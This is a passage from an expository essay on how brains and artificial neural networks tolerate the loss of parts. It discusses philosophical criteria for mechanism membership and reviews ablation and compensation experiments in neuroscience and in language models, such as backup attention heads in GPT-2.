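In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried a similar test on a much larger system, a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of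 the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform basic operations, such as adding binary digits, that many programs can use. The games differ in which operations they need and when, and another game would probably give a different list of important transistors. A researcher who treated the games as behaviours might see the opposite deficits as a double dissociation and wrongly conclude that the processor had a *Donkey Kong* transistor and a *Space Invaders* transistor.

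The comparison with brains is limited because the processor tolerates far less damage than a brain does, and the instructions that distinguish one game from another come from outside it. Jonas and Kording removed only one transistor at a time. The 1,565 transistors whose removal did no harm could include some that others can replace and some that the games never use. Removing several at once might distinguish the two groups. Testing every pair of the 1,565 would take about 1.2 million more simulations for each game.

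Even a complete list of the combinations of transistors whose damage stops *Donkey Kong* would not show that a particular group of transistors adds numbers. Jonas and Kording suggested that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the deficit would then more closely match what the damaged part does.

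## What kind of explanation suits a system whose parts are individually dispensable?

A list of the parts whose removal stops *Donkey Kong* would not explain how the processor runs the game. Many philosophers of science would look for a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities produce the behaviour. To describe a mechanism, researchers need a rule for deciding which parts belong to it.

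### Mutual manipulability

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability, the best-known rule for deciding which parts belong to the mechanism for a behaviour. A part belongs if changing its activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the idea with a worm that backs away when someone taps its head. Critics had pointed out that the retreat partly consists of the worm's neurons firing, so nobody can change the retreat first and then see what happens to the neurons. The revised rule avoids this problem by separating the input (the tap) from the output (the backward movement). A neuron belongs to the mechanism if three conditions hold: disabling it alters the response to a tap, stimulating it makes the worm back up, and it fires when a tap produces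 the movement.

The neuron's activity must also be similar in all these experiments. Enough stimulation could kill the neuron, but that would not show what it does after a light touch. Many of the stimulation experiments described earlier may have the same problem.

### The problem with dispensable parts

Applied to the hundred-vote example with 80 active units, a strict version of the rule leads to an absurd result:

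1. A part belongs to the mechanism only if changing that part alone changes the output.
2. Changing any one unit leaves the output on.
3. Therefore no unit belongs to the mechanism.
4. But removing all 80 active units stops the output, so at least some of them must belong to it.

Craver and his co-authors reject the first premise. They say that passing their tests is enough to show that a part belongs, but that some parts belong without passing. Either human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, for example, so removing one may have no measurable effect even though both normally contribute.

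This avoids the contradiction, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that if failing the tests implies nothing, the rule can never show that an explanation includes an irrelevant part. Craver's original account did count a part as irrelevant if changing it did not affect the behaviour and changing the behaviour did not affect it. An active vote meets only the first condition, because it switches on with the input, so its status is undecided.

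In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, Craver used a stricter standard. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop them, so he concluded that it is not part of the mechanism. Yet a single neuron in a population code would give the same results, since it becomes active during the task and removing it does not impair performance. Experiments on one part at a time therefore cannot distinguish a dispensable contributor from a by-product.

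### Removing sets, or holding the alternatives fixed

One repair is to apply the rule to sets of parts, since a pair can satisfy it when neither part does alone. In 2000, Kuznicki and colleagues reported that silencing either of two related genes in a worm had no detectable effect on egg cell development, but silencing both caused 97% sterility.

A critical set can count only if it has no unnecessary members, because otherwise idle parts would qualify too. With this restriction, all 80 active units belong to at least one critical set, and none of the 20 silent units does. Price and Friston use similar reasoning in their search for sets of brain systems.

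Explaining a behaviour by a set of parts works less well when some of the parts are backups. Removing both a primary part and its backup stops the output, so both are included in the set even though only one was working. The removal identifies parts that could produce the behaviour without showing which of them did.

Another repair is to hold the alternatives fixed while changing one part. If the alternative is a backup, this means keeping it in its actual, inactive state, as in the genetic case described earlier. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) develops one version of this approach, and the interventionist James Woodward developed another.

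Holding the alternatives at their actual values would not work for two copies, because the second copy is present and would keep the output on. Hitchcock and Woodward also allow the alternatives to take other values, provided that this change alone makes no difference to what happened. Switching off the second copy while the first is working meets that condition, and so does switching off 29 of the 80 votes, which makes each of the remaining 51 indispensable.

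Philosophers still disagree about whether such rules define causation correctly. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* objects that adding an inessential variable to the model can change whether the rules count one event as a cause of another. Andreas and Günther (2022) write that even sophisticated accounts of this kind fail in some cases. These objections matter less to an experimenter, who can report what happened when particular parts were held fixed. Holding the alternatives fixed raises a more practical difficulty, because it assumes that they otherwise go on working as before.

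### Mitchell's objection

Interventionists call this assumption modularity, meaning that an experimenter can alter one causal relationship in a system without altering the others. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* gives the example of a mousetrap. Pulling the hammer back by hand overrides the catch that normally sets its position but does not change how the spring drives the hammer.

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that in many biological systems, disabling one part can change how the others interact. By her figures, disabling a gene has little or no visible effect in up to 30% of cases. If removing every copy of a gene still has no effect, the remaining genes may have begun to interact in new ways. Researchers would then be studying the reorganised network rather than the one that normally produces the trait. Holding the other genes fixed would not help, because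 the relationships between them would have changed.

A computer model of the bacterium *E. coli* suggests how easily a network could reroute its activity. In 2000, Edwards and Palsson blocked 48 of the model's chemical reactions one at a time. Only seven were essential, and blocking 32 of the others slowed growth by less than 5%. In one case, the simulated cell lost its main source of a molecule needed to build fats, but made nearly as much through other reactions. But Edwards and Palsson assumed that the cell makes the best possible use of whatever reactions remain, so the model shows only that rerouting can work.

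Boone replies that a knockout with no visible effect is weak evidence of reorganisation. Other estimates put the proportion of such knockouts at 10–15%, and researchers may have missed the effect. Mice without one receptor seemed normal in a long series of tests until researchers made them swim and found that their coats held nearly twice as much water as usual. A German clinic ran standardised tests on more than 80 lines of altered mice and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95% of the lines. These results cast doubt on how often reorganisation happens, though not on whether it happens.

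### Replies to Mitchell

Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, concedes much of Mitchell's point. He treats modularity as a matter of degree and as a feature of a description, so the same brain might look non-modular when described in terms of judgement and emotion but more modular when described in terms of neurons. A simple backup gene is compatible with modularity, because an experimenter can disable the primary gene, vary the backup and watch the trait change. But if removing one part alters relationships throughout a network, Woodward accepts that a description of separate parts with fixed roles is the wrong kind of explanation.

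Woodward also notes that a simple machine is usually less reliable than its parts. If each of three links in a chain works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 73% of the time. The voting system, however, is more reliable than its units. If each of the 80 active units fails 10% of the time, an average of 72 still vote, and the total almost never falls below 51. When the whole is more stable than its parts, Woodward suggests, the explanation may lie in a general feature of the network, such as its pattern of connections, rather than in the details of each part.

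Boone defends modularity more strongly, arguing that apparent reorganisation is often ordinary feedback. In 2005, Swensen and Bean used a drug to reduce the sodium current in Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, and the cells kept firing in bursts. The reduction changed the shape of each spike, which roughly halved the opposing potassium current, so the net current stayed about the same. The smaller potassium current still affected the cell in the same way.

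The same study's results from mice that lacked one type of sodium channel from birth are less favourable to Boone. Their cells had more calcium current, and their potassium current had become less responsive to calcium. Boone regards this as compatible with modularity because the knockout caused the changes. But the relationship between calcium and the potassium current had changed, and the definition Boone quotes requires the other relationships to stay the same. Boone does allow that a system may be modular only over a particular timescale. This is probably the most useful part of the reply, because it implies that experimenters should measure the effects of an intervention before the system has had time to adjust.

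Anders Strand and Gry Oftedal propose following a part's effects in finer detail, one step at a time, and testing each step in a previously undisturbed system. In the *E. coli* example, we would ask whether the blocked enzyme normally affects the next reaction, whether changes of that size affect the one after it, and so on. The enzyme can then count as a cause even if blocking it barely changes the final output.

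An explanation can also cite a broader condition. If the trait does not depend on any single gene but does require at least one of three similar genes, then the presence of at least one of them makes the difference. Strand and Oftedal use the stability of biological functions to argue for causation at the level of the system. This is convincing when the system-level condition is specific, such as the number of active votes, but "the whole network works" would be too vague to explain anything.

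| Approach | Copies | Backup that reorganises the system | Weak votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one part | Misses both | Usually misses the primary part | Misses all of them |
| Remove sets | Finds both | Finds parts that can replace each other, but not which was working | Finds every active unit, but may need a huge number of tests |
| Hold the alternatives fixed | Finds both | Works only if the other relationships stay the same | Finds every active unit |
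| Follow the steps before the system adjusts | Shows what each copy normally does | Can find the primary part | Shows that each vote affects the total |
| Use a system-level variable | Whether at least one copy works | Whether any route to the output remains | How many units are active |

### The population as the unit of explanation

Naming the parts is still a natural way to explain the output when the parts are copies, but when they are votes, the total explains the output better than any list of voters, because a different 80 voters would have produced the same result. Many neuroscientists now make a similar claim about the brain. In 2019, Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham described a trend towards treating the population, instead of the single neuron, as the essential unit of computation in many brain areas. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden set out this "population doctrine" for research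 on cognition in 2021.

The doctrine describes neural activity geometrically. The firing rates of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a flat graph, with one axis for each neuron. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, and the set of all possible points is called the state space. The point moves as the neurons' rates change, but it usually stays close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions, because many neurons rise and fall together. This is called the activity subspace, and each of the directions that define it is a weighted combination of neurons.

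David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) contrasted two ways of explaining cognition. One, which they named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, describes particular neurons, their connections and the signals they exchange. The other, named after the physicist John Hopfield, describes how the activity of a whole population moves through a state space, and treats individual neurons and connections as implementing those movements. They favoured the second.

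Whether a circuit-level or a network-level explanation is more suitable depends on the system. The pyloric rhythm has a good circuit-level explanation because each crab has a single LP neuron with known connections, and its inhibition of other neurons helps set the timing. A monkey's motor cortex has huge numbers of neurons, many with overlapping roles, and an account of each one's connections might never reveal what they do together. Woodward suggests that the two kinds of explanation can support each other, since a network-level description may summarise many lower-level causal relationships.

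### A cause that neither neuron is alone

Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to an area that starts a movement if their combined firing rate is at least 6. Each normally fires at 8.

| Change | A | B | A + B | Movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Silence A | 0 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Silence B | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Lower A by 6 and raise B by 6 | 2 | 14 | 16 | Yes |
| Lower both by 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |

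Silencing either neuron makes no difference, so a search for indispensable neurons would find none. In the last two rows, the same neurons change by the same amounts, but only one of the two changes stops the movement. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, because lowering both rates lowers the sum, while moving them in opposite directions leaves it unchanged.

The set repair would identify A and B as a critical pair but would not reveal this difference. The sum also gives a more stable explanation than either neuron. Lowering A to 2 may or may not stop the movement, depending on B, but a sum below 6 stops it whatever the individual rates are.

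A and B are still causes in the interventionist sense, just as individual votes are. The movement depends on the sum, which is a feature of A and B's joint activity, not an extra force acting alongside them.

### Do subspaces explain or only describe?

Researchers usually find a subspace by identifying the few combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in recordings. These combinations may only summarise the data. Some philosophers with a strict view of mechanisms, including Craver, have argued that such abstract models explain nothing unless they also include details about the parts.

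The two neurons show why the worry is reasonable. If they always rise and fall together, recordings will show that activity varies along a single direction, A plus B. But the recordings would be the same if the next area responded only to A. The subspace would then describe the activity correctly but give the wrong idea of what causes the movement.

An intervention could show whether the next area responds to A alone or to the sum of A and B. Lowering A's rate by 6 and raising B's by 6 keeps the sum the same, so the change would have no effect if the area adds the two rates. It would stop the movement if the area responds to A alone and needs a rate of at least 3.

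Woodward argues that an abstract account can explain an outcome if it correctly shows how the outcome would differ under other conditions, and that standard seems right here. A subspace meets it if it predicts which changes in activity will alter behaviour, even if nobody knows every connection, but not if it only compresses recordings.

Subspaces can also explain activity that is puzzling at the level of single neurons. Many neurons in the motor cortex change their firing while a monkey prepares to reach, yet the arm stays still. In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported that this preparatory activity lay mostly in directions whose effects on the muscles would cancel out, like the opposite changes in A and B. However, much of their evidence came from recordings, and they had to estimate which directions affected the muscles.

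### Monkeys that moved a cursor with their neurons

A brain-computer interface removes that uncertainty, because the researchers choose how neural activity controls the output. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues used one in 2014 to test whether a subspace limits what an animal can learn. They recorded roughly 90 neural units in each of two monkeys' motor cortex, and the monkeys moved a cursor by changing the activity of those units.

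Each session began with a rule that the monkey could easily use to convert its neural activity into cursor movement. The researchers found that ten directions described most of the activity the units shared. They then changed the rule without warning. Some new rules used the same ten directions but gave them different effects on the cursor. Others required combinations of activity outside the subspace those directions span.

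A cursor might originally move right when the sum of A and B rises. Under a rule of the first type, it would move left when the sum rises, so the monkey could control it with familiar patterns of activity. Under a rule of the second type, it would respond to the difference between A and B, so the monkey would have to change the two neurons' activity separately, although they normally change together.

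The monkeys learned the first type of rule much better within a session, often in a few hours or less. The second type usually remained difficult, even though the researchers had tried to choose rules of both types that disrupted performance about equally at first. The subspace therefore predicted what the monkeys could learn, which a summary of past recordings would not necessarily do.

This is good evidence that the network restricts which patterns it can readily produce. It is weaker evidence about how the brain normally uses those patterns, because the researchers changed how a computer read the neurons, not how other brain areas did. The limits were not permanent. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn rules of the difficult type over several days, and that new activity patterns appeared as they learned.

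### Should experimenters use natural patterns?

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued in 2017 that experimenters should account for the natural structure of population activity when they disturb it. If neurons A and B always change together, silencing A alone gives the next area an input it has never received. Either an effect or the absence of one might then reflect how that area handles abnormal input. Changing both neurons together in their usual pattern would be a fairer test of what normal variation in their activity does.

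This is good advice for estimating normal contributions, and it explains part of the difficulty with the silencing experiments described earlier. But experimenters can't answer every causal question with natural patterns, so they may need to test unnatural ones too. For example, lowering A while raising B could reveal whether the next area uses both neurons, because that never happens naturally.

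Either kind is hard to carry out in animals because researchers would have to control many neurons separately while recording the rest of the population. In an artificial network, they can set the activity along any direction exactly.

### Is degeneracy a case of multiple realization?

Philosophers call a function multiply realized if physically different systems can perform it. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* compares this to running Microsoft Word on Windows, MacOS or Linux. The idea became famous as an argument against identifying each mental state with one type of brain state, since creatures with very different brains might share a mental state.

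Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that degeneracy is neuroscientists' own version of multiple realization. If she is right, evidence for multiple realization can come from comparing humans with one another, not only with octopuses. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, describe a study in which native speakers of Chinese and English did simple arithmetic equally well but with markedly different patterns of brain activity. One group showed activity near the language areas of the left hemisphere, and the other in visual and premotor areas.

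Critics of multiple realization have asked how different two systems must be to count as different realizations of the same function. Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them two realizations. A corkscrew that uses levers and one that is pulled straight out are better candidates. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for multiple realization often depends on describing the function broadly and the brain in fine detail. Two people's brains always differ if we look closely enough, but so do the ways they perform a task.

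These criticisms rule out some cases of degeneracy as multiple realization, but not all. The two ways of reading aloud plausibly qualify because they are different methods. Two sets of 51 votes do not, because both switch on the output by reaching the same total. The crab circuits lie in between. If two neurons have different conductances but in the same ratios, they produce their firing pattern in the same way. The case for two realizations is stronger if they reach a similar rhythm through different ratios.

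### Generalising from one brain to another

Ross describes a common argument that a higher-level explanation is better when many lower-level arrangements produce the same result, because it captures what those arrangements share. Degeneracy gives this argument some support, since a claim about a ratio of conductances, a total or a subspace may hold for two animals even when a claim about particular neurons is true of only one.

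A general claim about neural populations needs evidence from more than one animal. In 2023, Mostafa Safaie and colleagues compared population activity in the motor areas of different monkeys performing the same task, and did the same with mice. They could not match individual neurons between animals, so they mathematically aligned the main patterns of activity. The aligned patterns changed in similar ways over time, and a decoder trained on one animal could predict another's movements. Alignment maximizes the match between patterns, which makes some similarity likely, and successful decoding does not prove that the animals' brains use the patterns.

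A shared pattern at the population level still would not predict how a particular injury will affect a particular person. Two people could have the same subspace but depend on different neurons or brain areas for it. Even findings about one person's brain may not hold for that same brain later. De Wit and Matheson describe an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds and practised braille intensively for five days. Magnetic stimulation then showed that their visual cortex had become causally involved in their sense of touch.

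## Do artificial networks show the same pattern?

Artificial networks often keep working after they lose a part, and researchers have found evidence that this is due to duplicate parts, backup parts and many parts that each contribute a little. They have also found behaviours that depend heavily on one or two neurons, so causation in these networks is not always diffuse.

### Single units in image classifiers

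Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed more and more units, in random order, from image-classifying networks. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy after far fewer removals than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers also compared 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled training images. The five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

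Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. Memorizing networks trained this way tolerated the removal of up to about that fraction of their units, but their performance fell quickly beyond it. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because a memorizing network could withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of each piece of information. The result is consistent with such copies, though a performance curve can't show that any two units were duplicates. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, cite more direct evidence, an earlier finding that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons.

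Morcos and colleagues also measured each unit's selectivity, which is how much more it responds to one class of image than to the others. Selectivity barely predicted how much removing a unit would harm the network's performance. In one set of networks, removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes average accuracy, but found that it can badly reduce accuracy on a few classes. The average easily hides such losses. If a network recognises 1,000 classes and loses 30 percentage points of accuracy on three of them, its average falls by only 0.09 points. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which removing units one at a time confirmed the original result, but removing several together suggested that selective units were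 mildly beneficial.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

A few years later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backups in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small finds the right name to end a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 attention heads, including "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they removed the name movers, other heads that don't normally do this job took it over.

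*The Hydra Effect* reported something similar in a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though it had trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of teaching networks to keep backups.

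### Compensation without learning

This kind of compensation happens within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces each prediction. Every layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. If an experimenter removes a head from one layer, the next layer receives a different total and produces a different output, even though its weights have not changed.

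The model stores nothing when a head is removed. Restoring the head brings back the original output for the same input, and repeated removals don't improve the model's compensation. The monkeys with MT lesions improved over a week of practice, so their brains may have learned. A damaged network can relearn too, but only if someone resumes its training. The mouse premotor cortex is a closer parallel to the model's compensation, because the intact hemisphere quickly restored the other's activity.

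The response to an ablation is therefore evidence about the intact network, because its weights already determined how each part would react. It is less clear why training produced such reactions, since this kind of damage never occurs when the model is in use. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when this happens.

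### Backups that were already working

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2's name movers again with a better method. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one, making it about 13 times as likely. Removing the three main name movers only reduced this lead to 2.29, or about 10 times as likely. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

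That excess rules out votes that simply add up, but copies could also produce it. To tell copies from backups, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the activity they had in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. If the eight had been copies, freezing them would have made no difference, because copies do not change their activity when another copy is removed.

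The backups already made a small direct contribution to the lead in the intact model (0.57 logits), which rose to 1.68 logits after the removal.

Gong and colleagues turned the idea into a search method that ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the main heads are gone. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The method no longer found the backups when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it was not just detecting heads that matter in any damaged network. The evidence beyond this example is weaker. Across 12 tests with four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with independently measured compensation in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

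### Did the backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating parts always follow a fixed rule, which an ablation merely reveals, rather than switching on when another part is ablated.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron, they varied its activity in steps. A setting of λ = 1 is the neuron's normal activity, λ = −1 is its activity on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer at each setting. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

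E = a + gλ

Here, a is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and g is how strongly that contribution follows the earlier neuron. If g is negative, the component contributes more as the neuron's signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. Three invented components illustrate this definition.

| Setting of the earlier neuron | Opposing part (E = 1 − 3λ) | Silent backup (E = 1 − λ) | Working backup (E = 2 − λ) |
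|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (normal) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| λ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| λ = −1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

An experimenter who compared only the first two rows would see all three components compensate after a loss, although none of them changed its rule.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Sixty-eight responded reliably to the earlier neuron, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two new settings, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

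This is good evidence that compensation is often a proportional response rather than one that switches on only when a part is lost. The Purkinje cells described earlier responded similarly, since reducing their sodium current also reduced the opposing potassium current. A part that responds proportionally can still act as a backup by replacing what was lost. GPT-2's backup heads seem to fit the last column of the table, since they supported the answer even before the removal.

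Layers also counteract one another in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed a contribution more when they strengthened it and less when they weakened it. In one model the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. But GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

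### Less compensation in larger models

A single removal can set off several kinds of compensation at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost lead. About 0.32 of that came from heads that normally lower the predicted name's score and now lowered it less. Another 0.51 came from the net change in all the other heads and layers, and the remainder came from a final step that rescales the total.

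They then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text. In each model, they removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter, leaving it 0.38 logits short.

The largest model still had backups. In a second experiment, removing 0.85 logits of support lowered its lead by only 0.58, but the loss grew to 0.88 when the researchers also froze the heads that responded most. A single head provided at least 90% of the helpful response from attention heads in the model with 1 billion parameters, while reaching that share took 34 heads in the model with 12 billion. Because the larger model's backup was so diffuse, an experimenter who froze one responding head at a time could easily miss it.

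If the trend continues, removing a part from a larger model may measure that part's contribution more accurately. But the evidence covers one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored far more than a quarter, but in that study the researchers removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall, so the results are not directly comparable.

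### How many neurons does it take to change an answer?

Yavuz tested every combination of a small group of neurons, which is feasible because twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the main character as Simba and then the killer as Scar.

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never flipped an answer.

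| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest set that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions with two separate sets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Across all the questions, the smallest sufficient set ranged from one neuron to eight. In many cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. One set may be a copy of the other, but small effects from several neurons can also produce this result. Suppose eight neurons can each reduce the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four of them can flip the answer, and so can the other four. If the lead is 4.5, it takes five, and any two sets of five must share at least two neurons.

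The data follow this pattern. Separate sets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the model's lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

The neurons' effects were also close to additive, as one would expect of votes. The sum of the individual effects, reduced by about a fifth, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only about 1% of pairs clearly departed from additivity.

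However, Yavuz selected neurons that had, or were calculated to have, large individual effects. A copy or a silent backup has almost no effect alone, so this method would rarely select one. The results therefore show voting among neurons that matter individually, not that the whole network works by voting. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The intervention added a misleading signal as well as removing a correct one, so it was partly a stimulation experiment.

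In another experiment, Yavuz found an artificial counterpart to brain areas that supply only a steady drive. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a model with 0.6 billion parameters cut its lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing those neurons' activity with their activity from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

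### Behaviours that depend on a few neurons

Some behaviours depend on far fewer neurons. In the true-or-false experiments, Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in Llama, and a pair in each of the other three models, had a very large effect on the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activity with their activity on the opposite statement reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

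The researchers describe this as the neurons' share of the total effect, which overstates their share. Swapping every component in the same way would turn the lead into an equally large lead for the wrong answer, a change of 200%. The one or two neurons account for a little over a quarter of that change, which is still far from diffuse.

Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and is the largest model in this group of findings. Removing 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after that removal, compared with 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons. Goodfire does not say whether removing fewer neurons would have been enough or whether a different group would have worked as well.

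A small sufficient group may not be the only one. Yavuz reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that large language models can contain several sparse circuits for the same task. In one extremely sparse circuit, no single connection was essential.

### Networks that model cells

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that a second network had extracted. Removing two features together had, on average, 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. Of the 5,000 effects measured, 94% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

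Kendiukhov interprets this less-than-additive effect as redundancy, but two redundant copies would produce a greater-than-additive effect, because removing either one alone would change nothing and removing both would. Less-than-additive effects can arise when two parts form a chain, because breaking either link stops the signal and breaking the other adds nothing.

The measure might also explain the result. Kendiukhov's main experiment expresses an effect as the average change divided by its variability. If two features have equal effects that vary independently, removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the variability by only 1.41, so the measured effect is 0.71 of the sum of their separate effects. For three features it is 0.58. These figures are close to the reported ones, so if the combined removals used the same measure, features with no overlap could have produced much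 the same result. The experiment also covered only eight groups of three.

A second study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), tested attention heads that seemed to capture which genes regulate which. The task was to predict which genes change when researchers suppress a particular gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the top 50 "regulatory" heads, out of 324 heads in total, lowered the score to 0.701, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically reliable drop.

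The study attributes this to "distributed redundancy", meaning that the information is spread across the whole network. It also confirmed that the removals changed the model's internal activity, so the null result was not due to a failed intervention. But the study reports the same score, 0.704, for predictions read directly from the attention patterns of layer 13. If the removal tests used the same reading, removing heads from later layers could not have affected the score. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left it exactly unchanged. It might also explain why removing random heads had a larger effect, since the regulatory signal was concentrated in late layers and random heads would more often come from early ones.

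### Evidence that would separate the arrangements

Freezing the remaining parts of a network after removing one can reveal backups, as it did in GPT-2. If none of the remaining parts responds, removing several together can distinguish copies from votes, provided the score is sensitive enough to detect the loss of each vote.

| Finding | Most likely arrangement | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
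| Image classifiers lose little average accuracy without any one unit | Weak votes, along with units that matter for only a few classes | Joint removals scored separately for each class |
| Memorizing networks tolerate losses up to the dropout fraction | Copies | Whether groups of units respond almost identically to every image |
| GPT-2 finds the right name without its name movers | Backups that already cast a small vote | The same freezing test on less artificial sentences |
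| Later components oppose an answer less when its support weakens | Counterweights, which fit none of the three arrangements | Varying the signal in steps on other tasks |
| Separate sets of neurons can flip the same answer | Weak votes | Repeating the test with neurons chosen without regard to their individual effects |
| One or two neurons strongly affect a true-or-false verdict | A few strong parts | Searching for backups after removing those neurons |
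| Joint removals in Geneformer have less-than-additive effects | Unclear, but not simple copies | Comparing average changes without dividing by their variability |
| Geneformer's "regulatory" heads seem dispensable | Unclear, and they may be irrelevant to the test | Measuring the model's final output instead of an intermediate layer |

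## Which of neuroscience's strategies carry over to artificial networks?

Neuroscientists developed their strategies for brains, which they could record only in part and could rarely restore after damage. In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit's activity, copy the whole network and restore anything they remove. Some of the strategies therefore work better in artificial networks, but others rely on assumptions about noise or natural variation that these networks may not meet.

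### Intervening on directions

Changing activity along a direction, such as the sum of neurons A and B in the earlier example, is informative only if later parts of the system respond to combinations of neurons. In an artificial network they do by design, because each unit sums its weighted inputs.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Mark Oskin removed units and directions from a language model with 125 million parameters. Unusually, some of the model's units compute logical combinations such as "A but not B". One unit in the first layer separated common function tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing its output raised the model's average loss by less than 0.001 nats, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell by less than 0.1%.

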